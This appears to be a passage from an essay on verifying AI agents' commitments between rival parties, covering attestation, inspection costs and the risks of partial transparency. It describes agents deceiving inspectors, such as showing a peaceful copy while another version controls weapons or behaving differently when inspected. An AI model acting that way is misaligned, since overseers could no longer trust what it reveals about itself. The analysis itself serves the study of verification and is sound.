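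Software makes the problem worse, because a convincing fake takes almost no effort to make. An agent could put a peaceful copy in the box and keep a different version in charge of its weapons. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* acknowledges that agents must show that the code they share governs their behaviour. Neither the box nor multi-party computation solves this, since multi-party computation calculates the right answer from whatever inputs the parties supply, genuine or not.

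Secure hardware can help by signing a statement of which program it is running. The other side must then be able to check the signature and must trust the manufacturer, which may be difficult if the manufacturer is in a rival country. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) studies language models negotiating over inventions, where the seller's agent is told in its instructions that a secure environment protects the invention. An agent with no other evidence cannot distinguish a secure environment from a trap.

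A genuine copy might still mislead inspectors, because it could behave differently under inspection or its owner could replace the original an hour later. A surprise inspection of the machine in use would be like choosing a warhead from a deployed missile, but inspectors would learn nothing about copies elsewhere.

The safest arrangement is to give the inspected program control over whatever is at stake. In the sale of an invention, the secure environment holds both the invention and the payment, so any other programs the buyer and seller have do not matter. A secure environment cannot hold a country's tanks, so secure computation is much more promising for trading information or money than for proving military strength, unless it is combined with physical inspection.

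### The cost of checking

Coe and Vaynman argue that the cost of inspectors is usually tiny compared with the cost of arming or war. Time and false alarms are more serious problems. Marleau and colleagues estimate that one neutron measurement could take tens of minutes to hours, and doubt that inspectors could make many more than tens of measurements per object. Testing 1,000 warheads four times each, at an hour per test, would keep one machine running for more than five months. If 1 per cent of tests on real warheads failed by accident, they would also produce about 40 false alarms, each of which could look like cheating and might leak part of the design.

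Proofs about software can take little computation when the rule is simple. Perry and Zhukov expect their system to handle several updates a day. Checking how a large neural network would behave in a crisis is a much bigger task, and nobody has shown that rivals could do it with a reasonable amount of computation.

### Falling behind

Clifton warns that designing more transparent AI systems may be difficult and slow, so a developer that does so could fall behind a rival that does not. The ability to start a destructive conflict might also arrive well before the ability to inspect another system or prove anything about one's own. In the territory dispute, if the delay cut a strong country's chance of winning a war from 0.6 to 0.5, its payoff from war would fall by 0.1, twice what it hoped to gain from disclosure.

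Partial progress could do harm. Clifton notes that when commitments become more credible, some players may make more threats, and more of those threats may end in conflict.

Rivals could agree to slow down while they develop better methods of disclosure, but they would have to verify that agreement with existing methods. The INF Treaty suggests this is sometimes possible. Its inspections would have missed some violations, but both sides signed because they judged that inspectors would catch enough of them.
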